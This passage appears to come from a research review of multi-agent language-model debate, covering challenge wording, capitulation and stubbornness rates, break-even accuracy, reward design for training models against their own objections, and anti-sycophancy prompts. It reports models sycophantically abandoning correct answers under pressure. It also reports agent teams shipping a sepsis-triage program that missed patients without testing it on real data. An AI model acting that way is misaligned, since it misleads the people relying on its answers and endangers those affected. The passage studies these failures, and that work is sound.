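Giovannelli and Kent tested CHAL with OpenAI's o4-mini in every role. In debates about free will, the adjudicator's standards largely determined which side did better. An empiricist agent usually did better when the adjudicator considered logic alone or both logic and ethics. When the adjudicator considered ethics alone, an agent with a supernaturalist outlook did better, despite making similar arguments. Numbered claims let a reader trace why a position changed, but whether a challenge counts as valid still depends on the adjudicator's standards. The study didn't measure accuracy or compare numbered claims with ordinary debate.

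*PEAR* (Feng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy in a debate that records each criticism. A critic reads one peer's answer and reasoning, then gives a verdict and a justification. The peer accepts or rejects the criticism and may revise its answer. Across four benchmarks and six models, the method beat the strongest competing form of debate by up to 9 points.

Feng and colleagues attribute the gains to how they choose which agent criticises which. The system favours having a confident agent criticise an unsure one that gave a different answer. It also reduces an agent's influence in later rounds if its peers have often accepted its criticisms, because a persuasive agent may still be wrong. They tested the system with parts of this selection process removed, but didn't test the effect of the criticism's wording separately.

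### Review in teams of agents

Agents can review one another's work and still miss the most important fault. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of a project manager and eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

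The teams made less safe choices than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the remaining two.

The researchers tried three kinds of review: each programmer had a dedicated reviewer, programmers reviewed one another, or the manager reviewed everyone. Reviewers could approve the work or request changes, and programmers had to keep revising until it was approved. Each kind of review had an ordinary version and a safety-focused one, which told reviewers to test the effect on the whole system and request changes if they had any safety concern. None of the six versions reliably closed the gap, on this task or on a second one about recommending news articles.

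The most effective combination put one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change anyone's code, and had the manager write a safety requirements document. Averaged across the five models, it raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 32 percentage points over the ordinary team. On the news task, it raised the safety score by 8.5 points, while using a single agent raised it by 12.4.

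In the transcripts, agents in ordinary teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice that it was missing patients, or try to fix it, which may explain the gap. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap on the sepsis task but only 16% on the news task. The researchers observed these behaviours but didn't assign them, so the analysis can't prove that they caused the gap. It also left out the teams with reviewers, so we don't know why even the safety-focused reviews failed.

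In a debate, too, someone has to check the claims that matter most. A reviewer may make sound objections to one piece of code while nobody tests whether the finished program identifies enough patients. But the study measured the safety of the final programs, not whether reviewers' objections were true, so it can't show whether they objected too much or too little. It also used only Claude models.

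### Comparing the two wordings directly

No published experiment appears to have compared an instruction to challenge particular claims with an instruction to disagree while keeping everything else the same. Smit and colleagues changed how often agents should agree, and *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* changed how willing agents were to disagree, but neither changed what an objection had to target. Qiu and Gill compared two versions of a prompt to challenge claims.

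Qian came closest to testing such instructions, comparing a hostile tone with an order to take the opposing side. The hostile tone often led to agreement with reservations. The rubric for checking these labels defines this as supporting the peer's main position but having substantive reservations about its reasoning, scope or exceptions. The hostile wording may have led agents to dispute reasons more than conclusions, even though it didn't require them to name a claim. But the questions were about opinions, so nobody could count false challenges.

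The two wordings differ both in whether the agent may agree and in whether it must be specific, so a direct comparison would need four instructions, one for each combination.

| | Agent must object | Agent may agree |
|---|---|---|
| General objection | Say why the answer is wrong | Say why the answer is wrong, or agree with it |
| Particular claim | Name a claim that is wrong and say why | Name a claim that is wrong and say why, or say that you found none |

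Comparing only the top left and bottom right cells wouldn't show which difference mattered. Permission to agree might by itself remove most false challenges. Being specific might help only when someone checks the objections.

The researchers would give every agent the same saved answers, half sound and half containing a known error. They would count objections to both kinds and check whether each objection to a faulty answer identified that error. If the agents were about as good as agent A in the earlier example, the researchers would need roughly 700 sound and 700 faulty answers under each instruction to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 in d'.

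### Invented specifics

One objection to instructing agents to challenge particular claims is that an agent asked for a specific fault may invent one. The code reviewers described earlier and Qiu and Gill's first case study provide some evidence for this.

Asking an agent for a fixed number of faults makes reflexive disagreement more likely. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) describes a method in which a model names three specific flaws in its own answer. This seemed to work better than repeating the answer until successive versions were similar, but the researchers warn that the model may list three matters of style when it can't find three real problems. An agent should be able to report no flaws when an answer is sound.

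People make unsupported criticisms too. *HalluPeer* (2026) used a trained detector to look for false or unsupported statements in 13,803 human-written reviews for a machine-learning conference. The researchers checked 200 of the flagged statements and found the same kinds of errors they had catalogued for their benchmark. However, some of the flagged statements were exaggerated claims that reviewers had quoted from the papers. Anyone checking an objection therefore has to find out whether the unsupported statement came from the critic or from the work under review.

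An objection can also be specific and reasonable but irrelevant. In another of Qiu and Gill's cases, the task was to add one option to a program that writes tables. The reviewer asked what would happen if someone used the program to read a table instead. The critic didn't point out that this was outside the task. The main agent then made extra changes, and its solution failed the tests, while a single agent's smaller change passed.

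These examples support avoiding quotas and letting agents say that they found nothing. Agents also need a way to report a doubt they can't resolve. In Qiu and Gill's revised prompt, the reviewer has to answer a doubt with code that either confirms or refutes the bug. If the code shown does neither, the reviewer may have to stretch the evidence. CHAL avoids this problem by allowing an "unresolved" verdict.

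The main protection is that someone can check a specific objection. Checking quotations catches some invented faults, and running the code catches others. In the earlier example, agent B made 38 sound challenges and 33 false ones. Suppose B has to name the fault each time, and a checker throws out 23 of the false challenges but also 4 of the sound ones. That leaves 34 sound challenges and 10 false ones, which is better on both counts than agent A's 30 sound and 12 false. The combined sensitivity rises from 1.52 to about 2.0. The whole gain comes from the checker, since B's own judgment hasn't improved.

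Without a checker, requiring agents to give specifics could do harm, because all 33 false challenges would reach the other agents, along with details that make them more persuasive. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, GPT-4o was more likely to adopt a peer's wrong answer when it came with plausible but wrong reasoning.

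## How a challenged model decides whether to hold or yield

The effect of an instruction to disagree depends partly on how the challenged agents respond. A challenge does harm when an agent gives up a right answer under a wrong challenge (capitulation), and it does no good when an agent refuses a valid one (stubbornness). Researchers have to measure both, because an agent can avoid capitulation by never changing its answer, or avoid stubbornness by always changing it.

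### The break-even condition

Suppose a share p of the answers are right, and someone challenges every answer. Recipients correct a share r of the wrong answers and surrender a share k of the right ones. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − p)r − pk.

Challenges raise a team's accuracy only if (1 − p)r > pk, where p is the team's starting accuracy, r is the share of wrong answers that challenged models correct, and k is the share of right answers they give up. This means that p must be below r / (r + k). If r is 50% and k is 40%, the break-even accuracy is 0.5 / 0.9, or about 56%. A team that starts at 60% then loses 4 percentage points, and a team that starts at 90% loses 31.

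A critic that chooses its targets can do better. If it challenges a share H of the wrong answers and a share F of the right ones, the condition becomes (1 − p)Hr > pFk. Agents A and B from the earlier example each read 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones. A challenges 30 wrong answers and 12 right ones. With the same recipients, this corrects 15 answers and spoils 4.8 on average, raising the number of right answers from 60 to 70.2. B, which is told to disagree, challenges 38 wrong answers and 33 right ones. This corrects 19 and spoils 13.2 on average, for a total of only 65.8.

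The table shows how many of the 100 answers end up right if recipients still correct half of the challenged wrong answers but give up more or fewer of the right ones.

| Right answers surrendered when challenged | Agent A | Agent B | Random objector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.0 | 79.0 | 78.0 |
| 20% | 72.6 | 72.4 | 67.2 |
| 40% | 70.2 | 65.8 | 56.4 |
| 70% | 66.6 | 55.9 | 40.2 |

If recipients never give up a right answer, B is the best critic, and even the random objector beats A. B does worse than A once recipients give up more than about 19% of the right answers B challenges. The same instruction to disagree could therefore help one team and hurt another, even if the critic behaves identically in both.

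The calculation assumes that r and k are the same for every challenge. In practice, recipients probably yield more easily on hard questions and respond more to challenges that come with an argument.

### How often debating agents give way

Bertalanič and Fortuna found that Ministral 8B agents in debates abandoned 70.0% of their right answers to hard arithmetic problems after reading their peers' reasoning. That figure covers all exposure to peers, not only explicit objections. If agents abandoned right answers that often when challenged, challenging every answer would lower the accuracy of any team that started above 59%, even if the agents corrected every wrong answer.

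*Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) compares the two rates in a single score, which is above 1 when agents correct wrong answers more readily than they abandon right ones. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, the score was below 1 for two existing debate protocols, which puts the break-even accuracy below 50%. The paper's remedy, targeted engagement with peers, shifted revisions towards corrections under both protocols.

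Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, used Du and colleagues' cooperative wording with teams drawn from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. More answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. On CommonsenseQA, all ten teams scored 0.8 to 8.0 points lower after two rounds of debate than they would have by voting on their opening answers. On grade-school mathematics, six of the ten improved. Many of the individual differences are small enough to be chance, but the decline across all ten teams on CommonsenseQA is hard to attribute to chance.

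Wynn and colleagues also found that agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no peer shared it, which left no agent on the team defending it.

Challenged models don't always yield easily. In Qian's debates on opinion questions, agents changed their answers in only about 5% of turns, so challenges could do little good or harm.

### Holding and yielding measured separately

Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, measured how well a model tells right challenges from wrong ones. They used 327 questions and 17 challengers: 15 other models, a frozen copy of the model under test, and the model's own critique. The model answered each question once, and the researchers gave that answer to every challenger, so only the model's answer after the challenge could vary. A program checked the original answer, the challenger's answer and the final one.

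When the model was right and the challenger wrong, Qwen3-8B kept its right answer 53.3% of the time and Gemma-2 9B only 25.1%. When the challenger was right and the model wrong, Qwen ended with the right answer 84.1% of the time and Gemma 93.2%. A model that accepted every challenge would score 0% and 100%, and Gemma was not far from that. Abbasloo and Cheng describe this as close to unconditional surrender. A test that used only valid challenges would make both models look excellent, because it would not measure how often they abandon right answers.

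Three stronger models reviewed 121 cases in which one of the original models had given up a right answer. They judged that in every case the original model had conceded without valid pushback or only restated the challenger's position, rather than finding a better argument for a different answer.

Abbasloo and Cheng trained the models only to get the first answer right. The models' first answers improved, but when challenged, they still gave up right answers about as often as before.

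### Training a model against its own objections

Abbasloo and Cheng's solution, which they call Self-Disagreement, has one model play both sides. First, the model answers a question. In a separate context, the same model then argues against that answer. Finally, it returns to its original role, rules on whether the objector's answer is correct, and gives a final answer. A program compares the answers and the ruling with the known solution. Leaving out penalties for badly formatted output, the reward is

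R = T + βS + 0.4V − 0.5(capitulation) − 0.5(stubbornness).

T is 1 if the first answer is correct, S is 1 if the final answer is correct, and V is 1 if the ruling is correct. Each is 0 otherwise. The factor β is normally 1, but it is 2 when the first answer and the objector's answer are both wrong, because the model then has to find the right answer itself.

Suppose the first answer is right and the objection is wrong. The model earns 1 + 1 + 0.4 = 2.4 if it rejects the objection and keeps its answer, and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 if it accepts the objection and abandons its answer. If instead the first answer is wrong and the objection is right, the model earns 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 for accepting the objection and −0.5 for rejecting it and keeping the wrong answer. Either mistake lowers the reward by 1.9, so the reward doesn't favour holding over yielding.

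The objector must always dispute the answer's strategy and reasoning, even where they look correct. It never sees the known solution, so it can't save its objections for wrong answers. If the model met objections only when it was wrong, it could learn to give in every time without judging them. Abbasloo and Cheng also give no reward for the objections, so training never encourages the model to make them weaker. An agent like this would make many false challenges in a live debate, but in training the model needs them for practice.

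The table shows both models before and after training.

| | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a right answer under a wrong challenge | 53.3% → 88.9% | 25.1% → 89.5% |
| Ended right after a right challenge | 84.1% → 53.3% | 93.2% → 55.4% |

The trained models yield to wrong challenges much less often, but they now also hold against nearly half of the right ones. Signal detection theory can show how much of this change is better judgment, with a right challenge as the signal and yielding as the response. Both models got better at telling right challenges from wrong ones, with sensitivity rising from about 1.08 to 1.30 for Qwen and from 0.82 to 1.39 for Gemma. The larger change was that they became less likely to yield to any challenge, right or wrong, with the criterion rising from −0.46 to 0.57 for Qwen and from −1.08 to 0.56 for Gemma.

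Whether this training helps overall depends on who is challenging the model. Qwen gained 35.6 points in cases where it was right and the challenger wrong, and lost 30.8 points where it was wrong and the challenger right. Counting only those cases, the training is a net benefit if wrong challenges to right answers are at least 0.87 times as common as right challenges to wrong ones. For Gemma, the threshold is 0.59. A weak agent facing a much stronger critic might do better without the training.

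Training raised accuracy after a challenge by 12.3 points for Qwen and 15.4 for Gemma across the whole test. Abbasloo and Cheng attribute 11.08 and 14.83 of those points to better handling of challenges, and the rest to better first answers. Perfect decisions about when to hold or yield would have gained 35.2 and 47.4 points. Reluctance to yield can't explain all of the improvement. When the original and trained versions of Gemma received the same first answers and the same challenges from two outside models, the original scored 11.4 and 6.3 points lower. It still scored 7.5 and 4.4 points lower when it was biased towards its first answer so that it switched as rarely as the trained version.

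The improvement carried over to nine public benchmarks, where Qwen's average accuracy after a challenge rose from 50.0% to 55.9% and Gemma's from 19.9% to 37.8%. Both are small models, and every question had an answer that a program could check.

### Objections without content

Abbasloo and Cheng also trained Qwen against a fixed passage instead of real objections. The passage contains a complaint that the solution isn't rigorous, a warning that there may be "a subtle oversight somewhere", and a suggestion to start again, but no specific error or proposed answer. Training with it raised average accuracy on the nine benchmarks by 2.70 points, compared with 5.90 for real objections.

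Practice at being contradicted helps alone, but objections with content help about twice as much. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because changing the objection also changed the reward. The passage contains no answer, so the program always marks it as wrong. The model is therefore rewarded every time it rejects the passage and never penalized for stubbornness, which may explain some of the lost improvement.

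When Qwen3-14B, a larger and stronger model from the same family, wrote the objections, the improvement was 5.09 points, about the same as with the model's own objections.

Abbasloo and Cheng tested the effect of wording alone by comparing two instructions for a model that had just been challenged. Both told the model to revise its answer if the criticism was right and defend it otherwise, but one also required an explicit verdict on the challenge before the final answer. Without the verdict, the original Qwen and the versions trained without objections had capitulation rates 6.6 to 7.3 percentage points higher and accuracy 4.9 to 6.2 points lower. The original Gemma's accuracy was also 5.4 points lower. The prompts present the challenger as another agent, so this result applies fairly directly to debate.

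### How much the recipient can write

A challenged model may also need space to work out who is right. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked small open-weight models multiple-choice questions and then replied to each answer, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model could write a reply of limited length before choosing again. The break-even column is calculated from the correction and surrender rates.

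| Model and questions | Reply limit, in tokens | First accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers surrendered | Break-even accuracy | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 65.8% | 12.3% | 8.4% | 59% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 66.0% | 43.2% | 13.6% | 76% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 70.2% | 21.8% | 13.0% | 63% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 70.5% | 43.1% | 12.6% | 77% | +3.8 |
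| OLMo-2 7B, ARC | 1,024 | 76.6% | 36.8% | 12.8% | 74% | −1.2 |

With longer replies, the Qwen models corrected two to four times as many wrong answers, while their surrender rates changed much less. The same empty challenge slightly lowered accuracy with short replies but raised it with long ones. OLMo-2 7B lost accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, even with long replies because it started above its break-even point, though the loss is small enough to be due to chance.

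The challenge itself may have contributed little to these gains. Lee took each first answer from the model's probabilities for the four options, before the model had written anything, so its reply to the challenge was its first chance to reason about the question. A neutral request to think step by step might have worked as well. Testing this would show how much the pushback contributed.

Lee's results also show that a model can concede politely without changing its answer. OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its long replies on MMLU with a concession such as "You're right", yet it gave up only 19.7% of its correct answers. Counting concessions in a transcript would greatly overstate how often it gave in.

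Lee's challenges came from a user, but a debating agent would probably also judge objections better with enough space in its reply to work through them. A designer who limits replies to a sentence or two to save money may therefore make false challenges more harmful.

### Offering a reward for being right

Wynn and colleagues tried to reduce capitulation by rewarding agents for correct answers. They adapted the idea from political scientists, who have found that people's answers to factual questions show less partisan bias when they earn money for being right. Each agent was told that it would receive a payoff of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that its goal was to maximise its total. In the debate rounds, the researchers asked it to analyse its own solution and the others', then update its answer to maximise the payoff.

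The prompt failed to reduce how often agents abandoned right answers, no matter how many peers agreed with them, and in many cases they did so more often.

One likely reason is that the prompt changes the agent's goal without helping it decide which answer is right. Money can help a person with partisan bias, who may know the right answer but prefer to give another. But an agent that finds its peer's wrong argument convincing will expect to earn more by switching. The experiment doesn't show that rewards in general fail, because the payoff was imaginary and the wording of the debate rounds changed along with it. Abbasloo and Cheng used real rewards during training and did reduce capitulation.

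### Telling a model not to be agreeable

A more common approach is to warn a model against sycophancy. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested two such warnings. The "reflective" one is an instruction to consider whether a user's claim is correct before agreeing and to point out problems gently. The "assertive" one is an instruction to put truthfulness and "useful disagreement" ahead of the user's approval, and it includes the line "Do not change your answer merely because the user pushes back."

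The table shows how often two models gave up correct answers when a user disagreed, and how accurately they answered MMLU questions that contained no user opinion.

| | No warning | Reflective | Assertive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B yields to a bare claim or doubt | 57.4% | 21.8% | 43.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B yields to a claim with an argument | 89.7% | 79.2% | 89.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on MMLU | 57.0% | 35.9% | 54.6% |
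| Qwen2.5-7B yields to a bare claim or doubt | 51.3% | 48.3% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B yields to a claim with an argument | 72.1% | 70.1% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on MMLU | 67.9% | 57.7% | 52.4% |

The reflective warning worked well for Llama when the user gave no argument, but it also lowered Llama's MMLU score by 21 points. When the user did give an argument, neither warning helped much. Agents in a debate usually give reasons, so the results with arguments are the closest to debate. They suggest that a warning would offer little protection from a peer's false but well-argued challenge, though this is an inference because the arguments came from users rather than other agents.

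### Losing valid corrections

An instruction can reduce capitulation simply by making a model less willing to change its answer, whoever challenges it. Shapira and colleagues tested this by attributing the same claims either to the user or to a source they described as reliable, such as a textbook or an expert. The model had first answered half of the questions wrongly, and for those questions the claim was correct. Although the warnings mentioned only the user, models also became less willing to accept claims from the reliable source. The declines in accepting the user's claims and the source's claims had a correlation of 0.87 across four proprietary models and 0.90 for two open-weight models, which the researchers also tested with a method that alters internal activations.

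Models differ in the same way when they are given no warning. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21% of the time and the reliable source's claim 27% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted them 78% and 98% of the time. A test that used only wrong claims from users would make Opus 5 look like a much better judge, even though it also failed to adopt many valid corrections.

By the break-even formula, if an instruction halves both the correction rate and the surrender rate, the break-even accuracy stays the same, but a team gains half as much from a good critic and loses half as much to a bad one. Agent A's challenges, for example, would add 5.1 right answers instead of 10.2.

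When Lee altered Qwen3-4B's internal activations, the model at one setting gave up none of its right answers, down from 6.1%, but corrected only 1.5% of its wrong ones, down from 13.8%. Its accuracy didn't change. Lee also tried a system prompt telling the model not to change its answer without a reason, which had no measurable effect on either rate. Replies in that test were limited to 96 tokens, so the model had little room to look for a reason.

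Training can overcorrect more than instructions do. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* trained Llama 3.1 8B to resist unsupported pressure on a fact-checking dataset. The model gave up right answers 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also corrected wrong answers 48.9 to 53.7 points less often when it received real evidence. Training it to resist pressure and accept evidence at the same time made it give up right answers 26.4 points less often without reducing corrections, although this combination didn't work for every model and dataset.

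*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* reports a similar result in the test of tentative but correct suggestions described earlier. Models trained to disagree with users' wrong claims accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of the correct suggestions. Models that were prompted to think step by step instead of receiving this training accepted 60.9% to 75.2%.

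### Retreating into uncertainty

A model that stops agreeing with a wrong claim doesn't necessarily give the right answer. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked three models 12,165 questions drawn from Chinese web searches. The models could answer yes, no or uncertain. In some prompts the user stated a belief, and in others the researchers also told the model not to go along with the user's view unless it was true.

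The table shows how adding that instruction changed the results, in percentage points.

| Model | Right answers, user wrong | Uncertain answers, user wrong | Right answers, user right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | +2.7 | −1.9 | −1.1 |
| Qwen-Plus, with reasoning | +7.2 | +0.7 | −6.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.1 | +6.4 | −3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | −3.2 | +7.3 | −6.7 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | −4.3 | +13.7 | −10.2 |
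| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, with reasoning | −4.5 | +4.1 | −3.6 |

When the user was wrong, the instruction helped Qwen-Plus but not the other two models, DeepSeek and Doubao. Those two often stopped giving the user's wrong answer, but they also became unsure of answers they had got right. Without reasoning, adding the instruction turned 21.8% of DeepSeek's right answers and 20.9% of Doubao's into "uncertain". Liu and colleagues also found that, among questions each model had answered correctly before the user stated any belief, the share that ended as "uncertain" rose by up to 9.4 points.

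When the user was right, the instruction lowered accuracy in all six cases. If users were right half the time, Qwen-Plus would gain less than a point on average, and the other models would lose about 2 to 7 points.

The instruction may not fully explain the uncertainty. The same prompt also added rules for choosing each answer, including one to answer "uncertain" if the model lacked confidence, found the question ambiguous or had no reliable information. The plainer prompts offered the same option without describing when to use it. The added rules alone could have made the models more cautious, even if the prompt had not mentioned the user's view.

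In a debate, an agent that switches from the right answer to saying it is unsure makes no false challenge, but it also stops defending that answer. If the debate ends in a vote, losing that agent's vote could let a wrong answer win.

### From users to other agents

Apart from the debates that Wynn and colleagues ran, the evidence on anti-sycophancy wording comes from models responding to users, so applying it to debate is an inference. Models may behave similarly in debate, because Shapira and colleagues found that they adopt wrong claims from many sources besides users. But unsupported claims had less influence when they came from a neutral third party than when they came from the user, and more when they came from an apparent expert. A peer's influence may therefore depend on how the prompt introduces it.

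An instruction like the assertive warning would affect a debating agent both when it is challenged and when it challenges others. The instruction could make the agent slower to give up a right answer. It could also make the agent quicker to object to its peers, since it asks the agent to point out flawed assumptions and missing evidence. If every agent has the same instruction, the team may make more false challenges but also withstand them better. Finding out which effect is larger would require a single debate experiment that counts false challenges, right answers given up and wrong answers corrected.
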